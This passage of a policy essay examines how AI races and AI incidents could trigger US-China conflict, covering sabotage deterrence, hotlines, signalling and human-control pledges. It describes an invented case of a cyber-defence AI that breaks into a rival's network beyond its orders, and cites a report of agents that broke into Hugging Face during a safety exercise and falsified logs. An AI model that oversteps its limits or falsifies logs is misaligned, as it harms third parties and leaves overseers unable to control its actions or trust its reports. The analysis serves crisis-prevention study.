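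Small attacks are harder to deter. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a year's delay to B's AI is worth 0.3 to A and a war would be worth -5. If bombing B's data centres carries a 20% risk of war, the expected loss is 1, which is more than the delay is worth, so A shouldn't do it. If covert sabotage carries a 2% risk, the expected loss is only 0.1, and sabotage looks worthwhile even if it fails half the time. But if each side tried it ten times, with the same risk every time, the chance of war would be about a third.

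Reassurance means making peace more attractive. The two countries could develop some AI together, exchange technology or open their projects to scrutiny. Mueller recalls that Japan went to war in 1941 out of strategic desperation, and finds it plausible that Chinese leaders facing a decisive defeat in the AI race would feel the same. He acknowledges that reputations change slowly and that promises of future benefits can be broken. China's leaders might also not want to attack. They could let American companies do the expensive early work, copy the results and try to put them to better use.

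The three approaches can conflict. Hardening a data centre protects it, but leaving it exposed might reassure a rival that its owner will behave. Better tools for tracing attacks don't have this drawback, because they make punishment more believable without threatening anyone who hasn't attacked.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In 2025 Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang proposed using the threat of attack to create stability. They called the idea *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They argued that if one state made a bid for dominance through superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, and that no state would try because each would expect this response.

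*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes the threats in order of severity. The less severe ones include cyberattacks and "model poisoning" (corrupting a system so that it doesn't work properly). The most severe are to destroy data centres or the factories that supply their chips. A government might sabotage a project because it feared the rival's power, or because it expected the rival to lose control of its AI, which would endanger everyone.

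Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that MAD worked partly because a nuclear attack is unmistakable. A bid for AI dominance doesn't involve such a clear event. It might begin with a large training run, a change in how a laboratory uses its existing models, or an algorithm that a few researchers know about. MIRI, a research institute that considers superintelligence extremely dangerous, evaluates the proposal in *Refining MAIM*. It finds that MAIM in its original form doesn't meet the usual conditions for deterrence, such as a clearly communicated red line and a credible threat.

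Mazarr also objects, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, that intelligence about a rival's progress is unlikely to be good enough to justify starting a war. Mazarr adds that AI infrastructure is so spread out that neither the United States nor China could destroy the hundreds of targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. A state that reached superintelligence before an attack might also be able to block it, so each side would have reason to strike early or speed up its own AI development. Mazarr and two colleagues warned that the outcome could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

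Mazarr adds that MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War nuclear deterrence, which was stable because neither side could gain from striking first. MAIM requires both sides to be ready to strike first for as long as the race lasts.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a superpower would try to stop a rival from turning an AI lead into an insurmountable advantage. If they are right, governments will threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it, and the useful work is to make those threats safer. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* lists three requirements for this: clear escalation protocols, AI infrastructure that outsiders can see, and data centres away from cities.

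The last item shows how hard the design would be. Moving data centres away from people would reduce deaths in an attack, but it would also make a rival more willing to consider attacking. Mueller mentions that a state could do the opposite and put likely targets near civilians, so that a strike would look more likely to escalate. Transparency has a similar problem, because giving a rival a clear enough view of a data centre to reassure it would also show it where to strike.

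Better security could make the arrangement more dangerous too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, find deterrence promising but warn that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, the only remaining threat would be ballistic missiles. A government that wanted to stop its rival would then have to choose between doing nothing and committing an open act of war.

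The main alternative is for states to make their own AI hard to attack and stop threatening their rivals' AI. Mazarr suggests that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI, watch each other closely, stay roughly level in AI and prepare their societies for AI-related disasters. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly recommends that the United States invest in resilience and in ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons, instead of trying to win the race or slow it down.

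Resilience seems the safer policy if the worry is a shift in power, because it works without anyone having to judge when a rival has gone too far. But it does nothing to stop a rival from building an AI that nobody can control. A government that thought this was about to happen would still be tempted, perhaps rightly, by sabotage.

### Root's games

Game theory can show how two governments end up sabotaging each other when both would prefer not to. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) first models the United States and China as players in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Economic growth is highest if both cooperate, but in equilibrium each sabotages the other.

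Illustrative payoffs, which are not Root's, show the logic. If both states cooperate, each gets 3. If both sabotage, each gets 1. If only one sabotages, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each state gets 1 more by sabotaging, whatever the other does, so both sabotage and each gets 2 less than if both had cooperated.

Root then adds repeated rounds, the option of striking first and "wonder weapons" that a breakthrough might produce. Each addition makes competition worse. The effect of repeated rounds is surprising because repetition often helps players cooperate by letting them punish cheating later. Perhaps the threat of punishment matters little if one side expects a breakthrough to end the contest.

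Only the last addition favors cooperation. When Root includes risks that build up and threaten both countries, such as misuse of AI or loss of control, cooperation to limit the spread of dangerous systems becomes possible. In the illustrative game, suppose any sabotage creates a shared danger that lowers each side's payoff by 2 on average. A lone saboteur now gets 2, less than the 3 from cooperating. But a side that expects sabotage still does better by joining in (−1) than by holding back (−2). Peace becomes stable, but only if each government trusts the other to choose it.

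The games can't show which payoffs are realistic, and that is mostly what Fearon and the people who worry about wonder weapons disagree about. But the games suggest that it matters a great deal whether leaders see AI mainly as a prize or as a shared danger.

### What has changed in 2026

Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, give several reasons to doubt that either superpower would attack. Superintelligence is still theoretical, nobody knows whether cyberattacks could eliminate a rival's programme, and striking data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power over work that looks harmless. But they also take seriously the possibility that a government would risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban Missile Crisis, if it could see that its rival's AI was going through an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems.

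In 1962, American planes photographed Soviet missiles in Cuba, and President Kennedy chose a blockade over an attack. A rival state would have no comparable photograph of an intelligence explosion, which might look from outside like a data centre running as usual.

The speed of progress in 2026 weakens some of the reassuring arguments. Mueller assumed in 2025 that AGI would not appear before the 2030s, which now looks doubtful. Rendall and colleagues think the role of AI coding agents in AI engineering may already be the early stage of an intelligence explosion. It is getting harder for a leader to dismiss the idea as science fiction. Faster progress would also leave governments less time to agree on red lines or build data centres that can survive an attack.

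A better model does not strengthen an army right away, though, because factories still have to make drones and soldiers have to learn to use them. Mueller expected AGI to take more than a few years to spread through armies and economies after it arrived, and Mazarr expects progress to be gradual and uneven, with no single moment when one side gains control of everything. The biggest exception is cyber operations, because a state can use new software almost immediately. Fearon thinks that an AI able to disable an enemy's military networks while protecting its owner's could briefly give the owner's conventional forces a large advantage. If AI does cause a sudden shift in power, it will probably happen first in cyber operations.

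Faster progress might even make an attack less useful. Destroying a data centre does not destroy the methods its owner has learned. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people develop superintelligence on widely available hardware. Attacking a small number of targets would then no longer be worthwhile.

No government is publicly known to have used force to stop a rival from developing advanced AI. This is only modest evidence that none has, because covert sabotage would be secret. The open actions of the United States and China are more informative. The United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on advanced chips, and has allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. President Trump has also declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and in 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach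 AGI first, but a government that thought second place meant destruction would be unlikely to let its rival buy the means to catch up. According to Rendall and colleagues, China does not appear to be racing towards superintelligence, though they fear that American talk of a race could persuade it to start.

The closest precedents are attacks on nuclear programmes. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. None of the three countries had nuclear weapons. When China was close to its first nuclear test in the early 1960s, American officials considered an attack and sounded out the Soviet Union about it, but the United States did not attack. China could not retaliate with nuclear weapons then, but it can now. Such attacks can also backfire, as Iraq responded to the 1981 bombing with a larger and more secret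 effort to build a bomb.

An existing dispute between the United States and China is a more plausible starting point for a war than AI alone. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis there more likely to turn into war. Beijing might act earlier if it thought American AI would soon make an invasion impossible. Mueller notes that once a war over Taiwan had begun, either side might attack the other's AI industry to weaken its opponent, even if AI had little to do with starting the war.

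## Managing a crisis that an AI system has caused

When an AI system harms another country without orders, the government that operates it has to detect the incident, stop the system and establish whether anyone ordered the action. It then has to tell the other country, convince it that the message is true and reach a settlement over the harm. Governments have done this after incidents with ships and aircraft. Software makes the early steps harder, because the government responsible may be the last to learn of the incident. Meanwhile, the other country is investigating with different evidence and can retaliate at any point.

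### An invented case

Suppose countries A and B are in a standoff over an island. A's armed forces use an autonomous cyber-defence system to protect their supply network. At 02:00 the system traces an intruder to a server in B, breaks in and shuts the server down. A's forces had instructed it to end the intrusion but had not clearly confined it to A's own networks. B's forces also use that server to pass data from coastal radars to their air-defence command, so the command can no longer see most aircraft near the island.

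| Time | What A's government knows | What B's government knows |
|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | Its cyber system has reported a successful defence | Its air-defence command has lost most of its radar data |
| 02:30 | Nothing new | Someone broke in, perhaps to prepare an air strike |
| 03:30 | B's missile launchers are leaving their bases | The intrusion came from A's military network |
| 04:15 | Its own system may have caused B's alarm | Its leaders are meeting to discuss retaliation |
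| 05:00 | The system is off, and its commanders deny ordering an attack | A has not explained itself |
| 06:00 | As far as it can tell, nobody ordered the intrusion | A has blamed a machine, and B can't check |

For the first two hours, B knows more than A about what A has done. A's officers have a log entry that looks like good news, and they have no reason to check it until they notice B's launchers moving. B could ask for an explanation at 02:30, but asking would reveal that its commanders can't see. If B strikes A's cyber headquarters at 03:30 instead, A will think the attack was unprovoked, and each government will believe that the other started the fighting.

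Switching the system off may not be enough to stop it, because copies may be running on other machines and it may have left software in B's network. Wiping everything in a hurry will also destroy the records that could show what happened. B can't observe the shutdown. It sees only that the intrusion has stopped, as it would if an attacker had achieved its goal.

Finding out whether anyone ordered the attack takes even longer, because only a few officials know about A's secret operations. The general in charge of the system may honestly deny giving the order but not know what another agency has done. The answer may also be ambiguous, because nobody chose to attack B's radar network but somebody approved a system with loose instructions. B can reasonably hold A responsible for that approval.

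A could send a first message at 04:15 saying that its system may have caused a problem, that it is shutting the system down, and that it is still investigating. This is less satisfying than a denial, but A won't have to withdraw it, because it says only what A knows. If A waits until 06:00 to give a full answer, B's leaders have almost two more hours to conclude that the silence is deliberate. An immediate denial would probably be worse, because B has already traced the intrusion to A and would doubt everything A said afterwards.

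B can also learn about A's intentions without receiving a message. Suppose that at 02:30 B sees a 50% chance that the intrusion was deliberate, and an 80% chance that a deliberate intrusion would lead to an air strike within the hour. If an hour passes without a strike, the chance that the intrusion was deliberate falls to about 17%. A's most useful early signal is therefore to keep its aircraft and ships where they are. But A's commanders will want to raise their own alert when they see B's launchers moving at 03:30, and B may mistake that for the attack it was expecting.

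If B does not retaliate, A still has to make amends. It could help B restore the server, pay for the damage and explain what it has changed. If B has already retaliated by disabling one of A's networks, the two governments might agree that neither owes the other anything more, though that would be much harder if people had died.

### Why "it was the machine" is hard to believe

A government that had ordered the attack would probably also blame its AI system. Suppose the country that was attacked thinks there is a 50% chance that the attack was deliberate. If an innocent government would always blame the AI and a guilty one would do so 90% of the time, hearing that excuse should lower the estimate only to about 47%.

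Governments have falsely blamed accidents before. After the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May 1960, the United States said a weather research plane had strayed off course when its pilot had trouble with his oxygen supply. Nikita Khrushchev then revealed that the pilot was alive and in Soviet hands. In February 2023 China said a balloon over the United States was a civilian weather airship that had blown off course. American officials were sure it was for spying, though they reportedly came to think the wind really had carried it off its intended route. Even a partly true explanation can therefore do little to calm a crisis.

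Deniability is also useful to an attacker. A could watch how B's air defences cope without their radars, then avoid most of the blame by saying that a program was faulty. It could even use that excuse to delay B's retaliation while it prepared a second attack. If B accepted the excuse once, other governments would have more reason to try it. B may therefore want to make A pay for the damage whether or not it believes A, and consider A's intentions only when deciding whether to use force.

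The evidence that could settle the matter is likely to be secret on both sides. By sharing its logs, A might reveal which weaknesses its system exploited and which other networks it had entered, and B might not want to explain how it traced the intrusion. Even complete logs may be wrong, because an agent can tamper with them. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they were doing.

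Earlier promises can make a true explanation sound worse. Suppose state A has pledged that people control all its important cyber operations, and then truthfully says that an AI system carried one out without orders. State B will conclude either that somebody ordered the operation or that the pledge was false.

### Signals that cost something

A can make its account more believable by doing something a guilty government would be reluctant to do. Suppose an innocent A would be willing to shut down its autonomous cyber systems and open its logs 60% of the time, while a guilty A would do so only 5% of the time. If B initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the attack was deliberate, its estimate falls to about 8% if A takes these steps and rises to about 70% if A refuses. An innocent government that can't release its logs without exposing other secrets would therefore look more suspicious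 than if nobody had expected it to release them.

Shutting systems down is a fairly good signal because a government in the middle of an attack would need them for its next move. But B can't easily verify that software is off, and A would be exposed to the intruder its system was chasing. Moving ships away from the island would be easier to see. A government that distrusts its rival may find either step too dangerous unless the rival does something similar.

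If A shares its logs, B may suspect that A forged them. A could reduce that worry by regularly giving a neutral country a *cryptographic hash* of its logs, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered an entry. After an incident, A could show B the relevant log and let B check it against the code. If they matched, B would know that A had not changed the log since depositing the code, but not that the log was complete or accurate in the first place.

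Paying compensation is weak evidence that an attack was an accident, because a great power that had attacked on purpose could easily afford it, but it is more useful for ending a dispute. After the United States bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, President Clinton apologised, and a senior American diplomat flew to Beijing to explain how the planners had chosen the wrong building. China rejected the explanation. The United States later agreed to pay $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead, and $28 million for the building. China agreed to pay about $2.9 million for damage that protesters had done to American diplomatic buildings. Relations recovered even though many Chinese people still thought the bombing was deliberate.

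### Hotlines and rules at sea

During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, one of Khrushchev's letters took about 12 hours to reach Kennedy. The following year, the two governments set up a direct line between Moscow and Washington. It was a teleprinter link, though popular accounts often describe it as a red telephone. Written messages gave each side time to translate carefully and reduced the risk of mishearing. Operators staffed the line around the clock and tested it constantly, and a radio circuit served as a backup.

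The two leaders first used the line in a crisis during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked the American intelligence ship Liberty, in what Israel called a mistake, President Johnson told Moscow that the American aircraft heading for the area were only going to investigate. His message addressed almost exactly the problem in the invented case by explaining a military movement before the other side could misread it. But leaders can send threats over a hotline as quickly as reassurances. Two days later, the Soviet premier used it to warn that his country might take military action if Israel did not stop fighting, and Johnson responded by moving American ships closer to Syria.

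The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement dealt with dangerous behaviour before it became a crisis. American and Soviet ships had been harassing one another for years, and in May 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days. Under the agreement, the navies promised not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at each other's ships, to warn of dangerous exercises and to report collisions through their naval attachés. Officers also met every year to review incidents, even after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

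Serious incidents at sea between the United States and the Soviet Union became less common after the two countries signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972. It is hard to say how much the agreement contributed, because relations were already improving. It didn't cover submerged submarines, and in 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, though nobody opened fire. A similar agreement would be harder to apply to software, because both crews can usually see and photograph a near miss at sea, whereas the victim of a cyber intrusion may have the only evidence that it happened.

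The United States and China have a similar arrangement. Their defence ministers signed a maritime safety agreement in January 1998, the first confidence-building measure between the two armed forces, according to World Journal's *與川習會同時 美中兩軍上海會晤 磋商海空相遇準則* (2026). Officers usually meet twice a year under the agreement. In 2026 they met in Hawaii in May and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, where they reviewed how well both sides had followed their rules for encounters at sea and in the air, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026).

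Talking during a crisis has gone much worse. War on the Rocks recounts that President Jiang Zemin refused Clinton's call for several days after the embassy bombing. After the collision near Hainan in 2001, China's foreign ministry waited 12 hours to answer the Americans. Beijing suspended the military hotline in August 2022, when the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. Chinese officials refused American calls about the balloon in February 2023. The two countries agreed to restore the hotline in November 2023 but have made little use of it, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*.

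Carla Freeman, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the way the Chinese government works makes this silence likely. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* quotes her explaining that nobody in the system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leaders have agreed on a response, which may take days. Junior officers have little freedom to speak before then. If she is right, a new hotline would not help much unless China also gave the person answering it more authority.

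China may also be wary because an aggrieved government may not want to look eager to talk, and because a reliable way to defuse incidents could encourage American forces to operate closer to China. In the invented case, A would benefit most from talking quickly, but B might prefer to leave A worrying.

### The proposals and the channel of 2026

In September 2026, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University published proposals for handling AI incidents between the United States and China. Both had taken part in a dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. An earlier contribution from that dialogue, Xiao's in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, called for the two countries to recognise each other's red lines.

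Sisson argues that only people should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang wants explicit red lines against AI deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and he wants energy, finance and healthcare to be protected too. He also wants the two governments to define "meaningful human control" together, so that they can't use the phrase to justify different amounts of autonomy.

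Jiang's proposed military hotline would let a government say that an unusual AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The last message is probably the most useful, because in the invented case A could have sent it well before it knew what had happened. The Straits Times reports that neither government has publicly endorsed the two experts' proposals.

The governments agreed to something similar within weeks. Near the end of President Xi's visit to Washington in September, they announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which closely match except that the White House version refers to "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng* reports that Trump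 said he spent relatively little of his time with Xi on the subject.

There is no public sign that the channel works yet. VietNamNet pointed out that in September neither government had explained what counted as an incident or which agency would use the channel. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that public statements still did not identify who would staff it or what would follow an alert.

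The organisers of the talks suggest who might run it. China's commerce ministry said the two countries held their first AI dialogue under their trade consultation arrangements, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led it. According to Fudan University, a practical reason for this is that the trade teams already talk often and have a fairly stable relationship. But in the invented case, the person deciding whether to fire missiles most needed A's message. A message to a trade official would help only if that official could reach the military leadership within minutes.

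China and the United States are discussing military crisis communication in separate talks. Xinhua's *Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention* (2026) reported in September that the armed forces would sign a memorandum "as soon as possible". Defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communication and additional channels, but UA.News reported that the American side gave no details of specific agreements. It isn't clear which set of officials would speak first if a military AI system caused an incident.

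The new channel's scope is also unclear. Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* describes a possible notification system that would cover rogue AI agents anywhere in the world and autonomous actions that the other side could mistake for an attack. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country would be likely to trigger use of the channel. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected a narrower focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that closed a hospital. Sisson would include both deliberate attacks with AI and accidents in AI research, and would quickly bring in both leaders if an incident affected nuclear command systems.

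A low threshold would produce many notices about minor break-ins, which officials might start to ignore, while a high one could exclude an intrusion like the one in the invented case, which destroyed nothing and hurt nobody but blinded an air-defence command. A threshold based only on damage would therefore suit military networks poorly, because the access an AI system has gained can matter more than the damage it has done.

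Neither government can report an incident that it doesn't know about. Triolo thinks both would first need rules that make large AI companies report serious incidents at home, and then technical staff to handle the reports. OpenAI, for example, took months to tell Australia about the Medicare breach. Companies may resist sharing embarrassing details with their own government if it might pass them on to a rival. Triolo expects the channel's survival to depend on how well it protects sensitive information. CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address*, which also calls for a standing incident channel, argues that the two countries could start cooperating on AI without exchanging source code, classified data or model parameters.

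Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* reported that they were due to work out the details of the channel that day, but the public accounts of the meeting give none. China's statement promised more cooperation on AI and an action plan for "strategic stability", according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The White House had not released its own account when CNA published its review, *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, shortly after the summit. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the next round of the AI dialogue would be on 27 November, so the detailed work may have passed to officials.

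The main addition at Shenzhen was a spoken understanding. Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included this understanding. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports both Bessent's words and Xinhua's account, in which Xi spoke more generally of keeping AI under human control. Neither government has defined a major military action, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, so A could argue that its cyber-defence system was doing routine maintenance, while B could argue that shutting down its radar data was an act of war.

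In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren find from the maritime talks that Washington and Beijing can keep a dialogue going if they meet regularly, keep its scope narrow and both see some value in it. Partly on that basis, they recommend a standing body for AI incidents. Regular meetings would also let the two sides rehearse their response to an incident. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that there were still few concrete scenarios for how AI errors could start or escalate a war. Officials who worked through such a scenario together might discover that a notice would reach the wrong ministry, or that nobody on duty overnight had permission to reply.

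### Whether a hotline is fast enough

One objection is that two automated systems could do most of their damage before anyone picked up a phone. Jiang accepts that automated cyber exchanges could escalate too quickly for people to intervene. In the invented case, if B's defences had struck back at 02:01 and A's had answered a minute later, both countries might have lost important networks before either government had called a meeting. The attacks might also have disabled the hotline, unless it ran on separate equipment.

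Only limits that both sides had built into their systems beforehand could have stopped that exchange. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* suggests technical talks on automated "firebreaks" in command systems, which would block AI-enabled actions that lead towards nuclear escalation. A could also let its system send B an automatic warning that the system had exceeded its limits. This would be faster than a call, but an attacker could send the same message to buy time.

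A hotline is more useful after the intrusion, while B's leaders are deciding how to respond. A cyber system can disable a server in seconds, but B's leaders would probably need minutes or hours to order a missile strike in response. In the invented case, they were still discussing retaliation more than two hours after the intrusion, so even a message that took 20 minutes to arrive could have affected their decision. The objection that a hotline is too slow is much stronger if B has authorised machines to fire missiles in response to a cyberattack, or if its leaders think they must launch their nuclear weapons within ten minutes or lose them.

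China's record suggests that the longest delay would come from the people receiving the message. But B's leaders could benefit from A's message without replying, as long as they read it before deciding what to do. A written channel may therefore suit Beijing better than a telephone, because a duty officer could pass a text to the leadership without speaking on China's behalf.

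## Rules governments can set before a crisis

A hotline helps only after something has gone wrong, but governments can also decide in advance what machines may do without an order and what people must check before using force. Governments have agreed most readily that machines should not launch nuclear weapons, though leaders already had strong reasons to prevent that.

### Human control of nuclear launch

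In August 2022 the United States, Britain and France jointly promised human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions about nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. Presidents Biden and Xi made a narrower promise on 16 November 2024, affirming "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Dawn's *Xi says China ready to work with Trump administration* reported that an official Chinese summary made the same point. India endorsed the principle at the UN in October 2026, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). Russia is not known to have made a comparable pledge.

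The 2022 wording could cover the warnings that reach a president, since few things inform a launch decision more. The Biden-Xi statement covers only the decision itself, so a leader could keep that promise and still launch in response to an AI system's false warning of an attack.

Nuclear states are most interested in using AI in the areas that the narrower promise does not cover. American, Chinese and Russian sources all identify uses for AI in early warning, command decisions and targeting, according to a comparison reproduced in the Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026). Some Russian sources also mention planning retaliation. The Arms Control Association notes that there are no agreed definitions or limits for any of these uses.

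US law has a similar gap. Section 1638 of the defence act for 2025, which the AGORA database reproduces in *Sense of Congress with respect to use of artificial intelligence*, makes it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. These include checks that an order is genuine and the need for "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision. The section protects the steps between the president's decision and the launch, but not the information the president relies on. In the same section, Congress encouraged the use of AI in early warning, communications and planning. Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, presents this combination as the provision's purpose in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*. The section contains no penalties or duty to report. A Senate bill would go further and forbid the Pentagon to use AI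 to execute a nuclear launch, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence*.

The UN General Assembly tried to close the gap in December 2025 with resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*. It demands human control over the whole system of nuclear command, control and communications, and urges nuclear states to publish policies that put this into practice. The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. No nuclear-armed state voted in favour. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, and RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* lists China, India and Pakistan among those that abstained. The three governments that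 made the 2022 pledge thus opposed a resolution with much the same aim. According to the Observer Research Foundation, the major nuclear powers withheld support because they wanted to avoid commitments that might constrain them later.

On 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called for human control of all such weapons at a UN conference, but all nine nuclear-armed states had boycotted it, according to The Straits Times' *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*.

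### Are the nuclear pledges worth much?

Singer calls measures of this kind purely symbolic. In the AI Frontiers essay, he argues that Biden and Xi agreed easily because neither would ever have considered giving a machine the decision. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, similarly said the agreement did not come from any worry that either country was about to hand over control, The Edge Singapore reported. He called the principle "a good place to start".

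Supporters hope that a narrow promise will lead to broader ones. CounterPunch's *Is Artificial Intelligence in Charge of Nuclear Weapons?* (2026) quotes the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which described the UN resolution as "a major steppingstone" because it draws attention to how AI could cause unintended escalation before anyone decides to launch. A promise that is easy to make today could also matter later. If a future leader feared that a rival could find all the country's missiles, automated retaliation might look attractive, and officers who opposed it could point to a public commitment.

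Singer seems right about the United States and China, which have missile submarines and little need to automate retaliation. A norm would do more good in a small nuclear state that fears losing its leader in a first strike. North Korea is the clearest example, and it voted against the resolution.

A pledge not to let machines launch nuclear weapons by themselves could leave most of the risk of a launch in place. Suppose, using invented figures, that the yearly chance of a machine launching them by itself is 0.01%, and the yearly chance of a leader launching them because of a false warning is 0.2%. A perfect ban on machine launch would lower the total from 0.21% to 0.2%, while halving the risk from false warnings would lower it to 0.11%.

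A rule about attack warnings would therefore be more valuable. The United States already tries to confirm a missile attack with two kinds of sensor, usually infrared satellites and ground radar. A government could require officers to see the data from each separately before any AI system combines them. A single software fault would then be less likely to make both falsely show an attack. Checking them separately would take a little time, and officers might still trust the combined picture more.

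### Rules for autonomous weapons

The main US rule for conventional systems is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, which the department last rewrote in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon may select its own targets without a person approving every shot, if people used suitable judgment when they designed, tested and deployed it. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but the deputy secretary can waive that review if the military need is urgent.

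There is no clear public sign that the department replaced the directive in 2026, and the Senate bill treats it as the standard for autonomous weapons. Congress's defence act for 2026 includes a provision on waivers, which the Institute for Law & AI lists among the act's notable sections on AI. Demand for these weapons is growing. In September Hegseth announced a new command focused on developing them, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

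The directive has two gaps that matter for the direct pathway. Human-supervised automated defences that protect a ship or base don't need the senior review, even though two such defences could start firing at each other. The directive also excludes cyber capabilities, so if country A in the invented radar case were the United States, the directive would not have covered the system that blinded B's air defences.

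In 2023, the United States promoted a non-binding Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. More than 50 countries have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. The endorsing countries agree that senior officials should oversee the most consequential uses of AI, that staff should learn about automation bias, and that people should be able to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. The first version also included a commitment to human control of nuclear weapons, but the revised version that November left it out.

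American support for such efforts has since weakened. In 2024 the United States voted for a General Assembly resolution on military AI, but in 2025 it voted against a similar one. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, quotes the American explanation that the resolution could lead to "a global governance regime" with central control over the technology. In practice, the 2025 resolution only arranged three days of informal talks and a summary of them.

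Many other governments want binding rules. In October 2026, 163 states voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. In November, about 100 countries backed regulation at a UN conference on conventional weapons, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed it, according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026). The conference works by consensus, so any country can block an agreement. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other countries proposed starting negotiations, but their proposal failed. América TeVé's *Naciones en la ONU sobre robots asesinos con IA acuerdan más diálogos* reports that delegates agreed only to work on a possible accord by 2028.

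### Limits that keep a clash small

Armed forces don't have to wait for a treaty to build weapons that are less likely to escalate a clash. Directive 3000.09 already requires an autonomous weapon to finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request instructions.

Limits on time and area mainly restrict how far a mistake can spread. A drone that flies at 150 km/h and can stay up for two hours could travel 300 km after losing contact. If its software makes it land after ten minutes without contact, it can travel at most 25 km, so it might come down in the sea rather than on a rival's coast.

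Limits on targets probably matter more. In the earlier example of two navies, if only a person could order an attack on a ship, aircraft or base, B's drones could not have fired at A's radar on their own, and the exchange would have ended with one lost drone. A navy following this rule would lose some ammunition, but its commanders could still order a counterattack within minutes.

People also need the authority to halt a system and a way to do it. Jamming makes this difficult. If a drone stops whenever it loses contact, an enemy can disable it by jamming the link, but if it carries on, its own side can't call it back. A compromise is to let it continue only briefly and only inside an area its commander approved beforehand.

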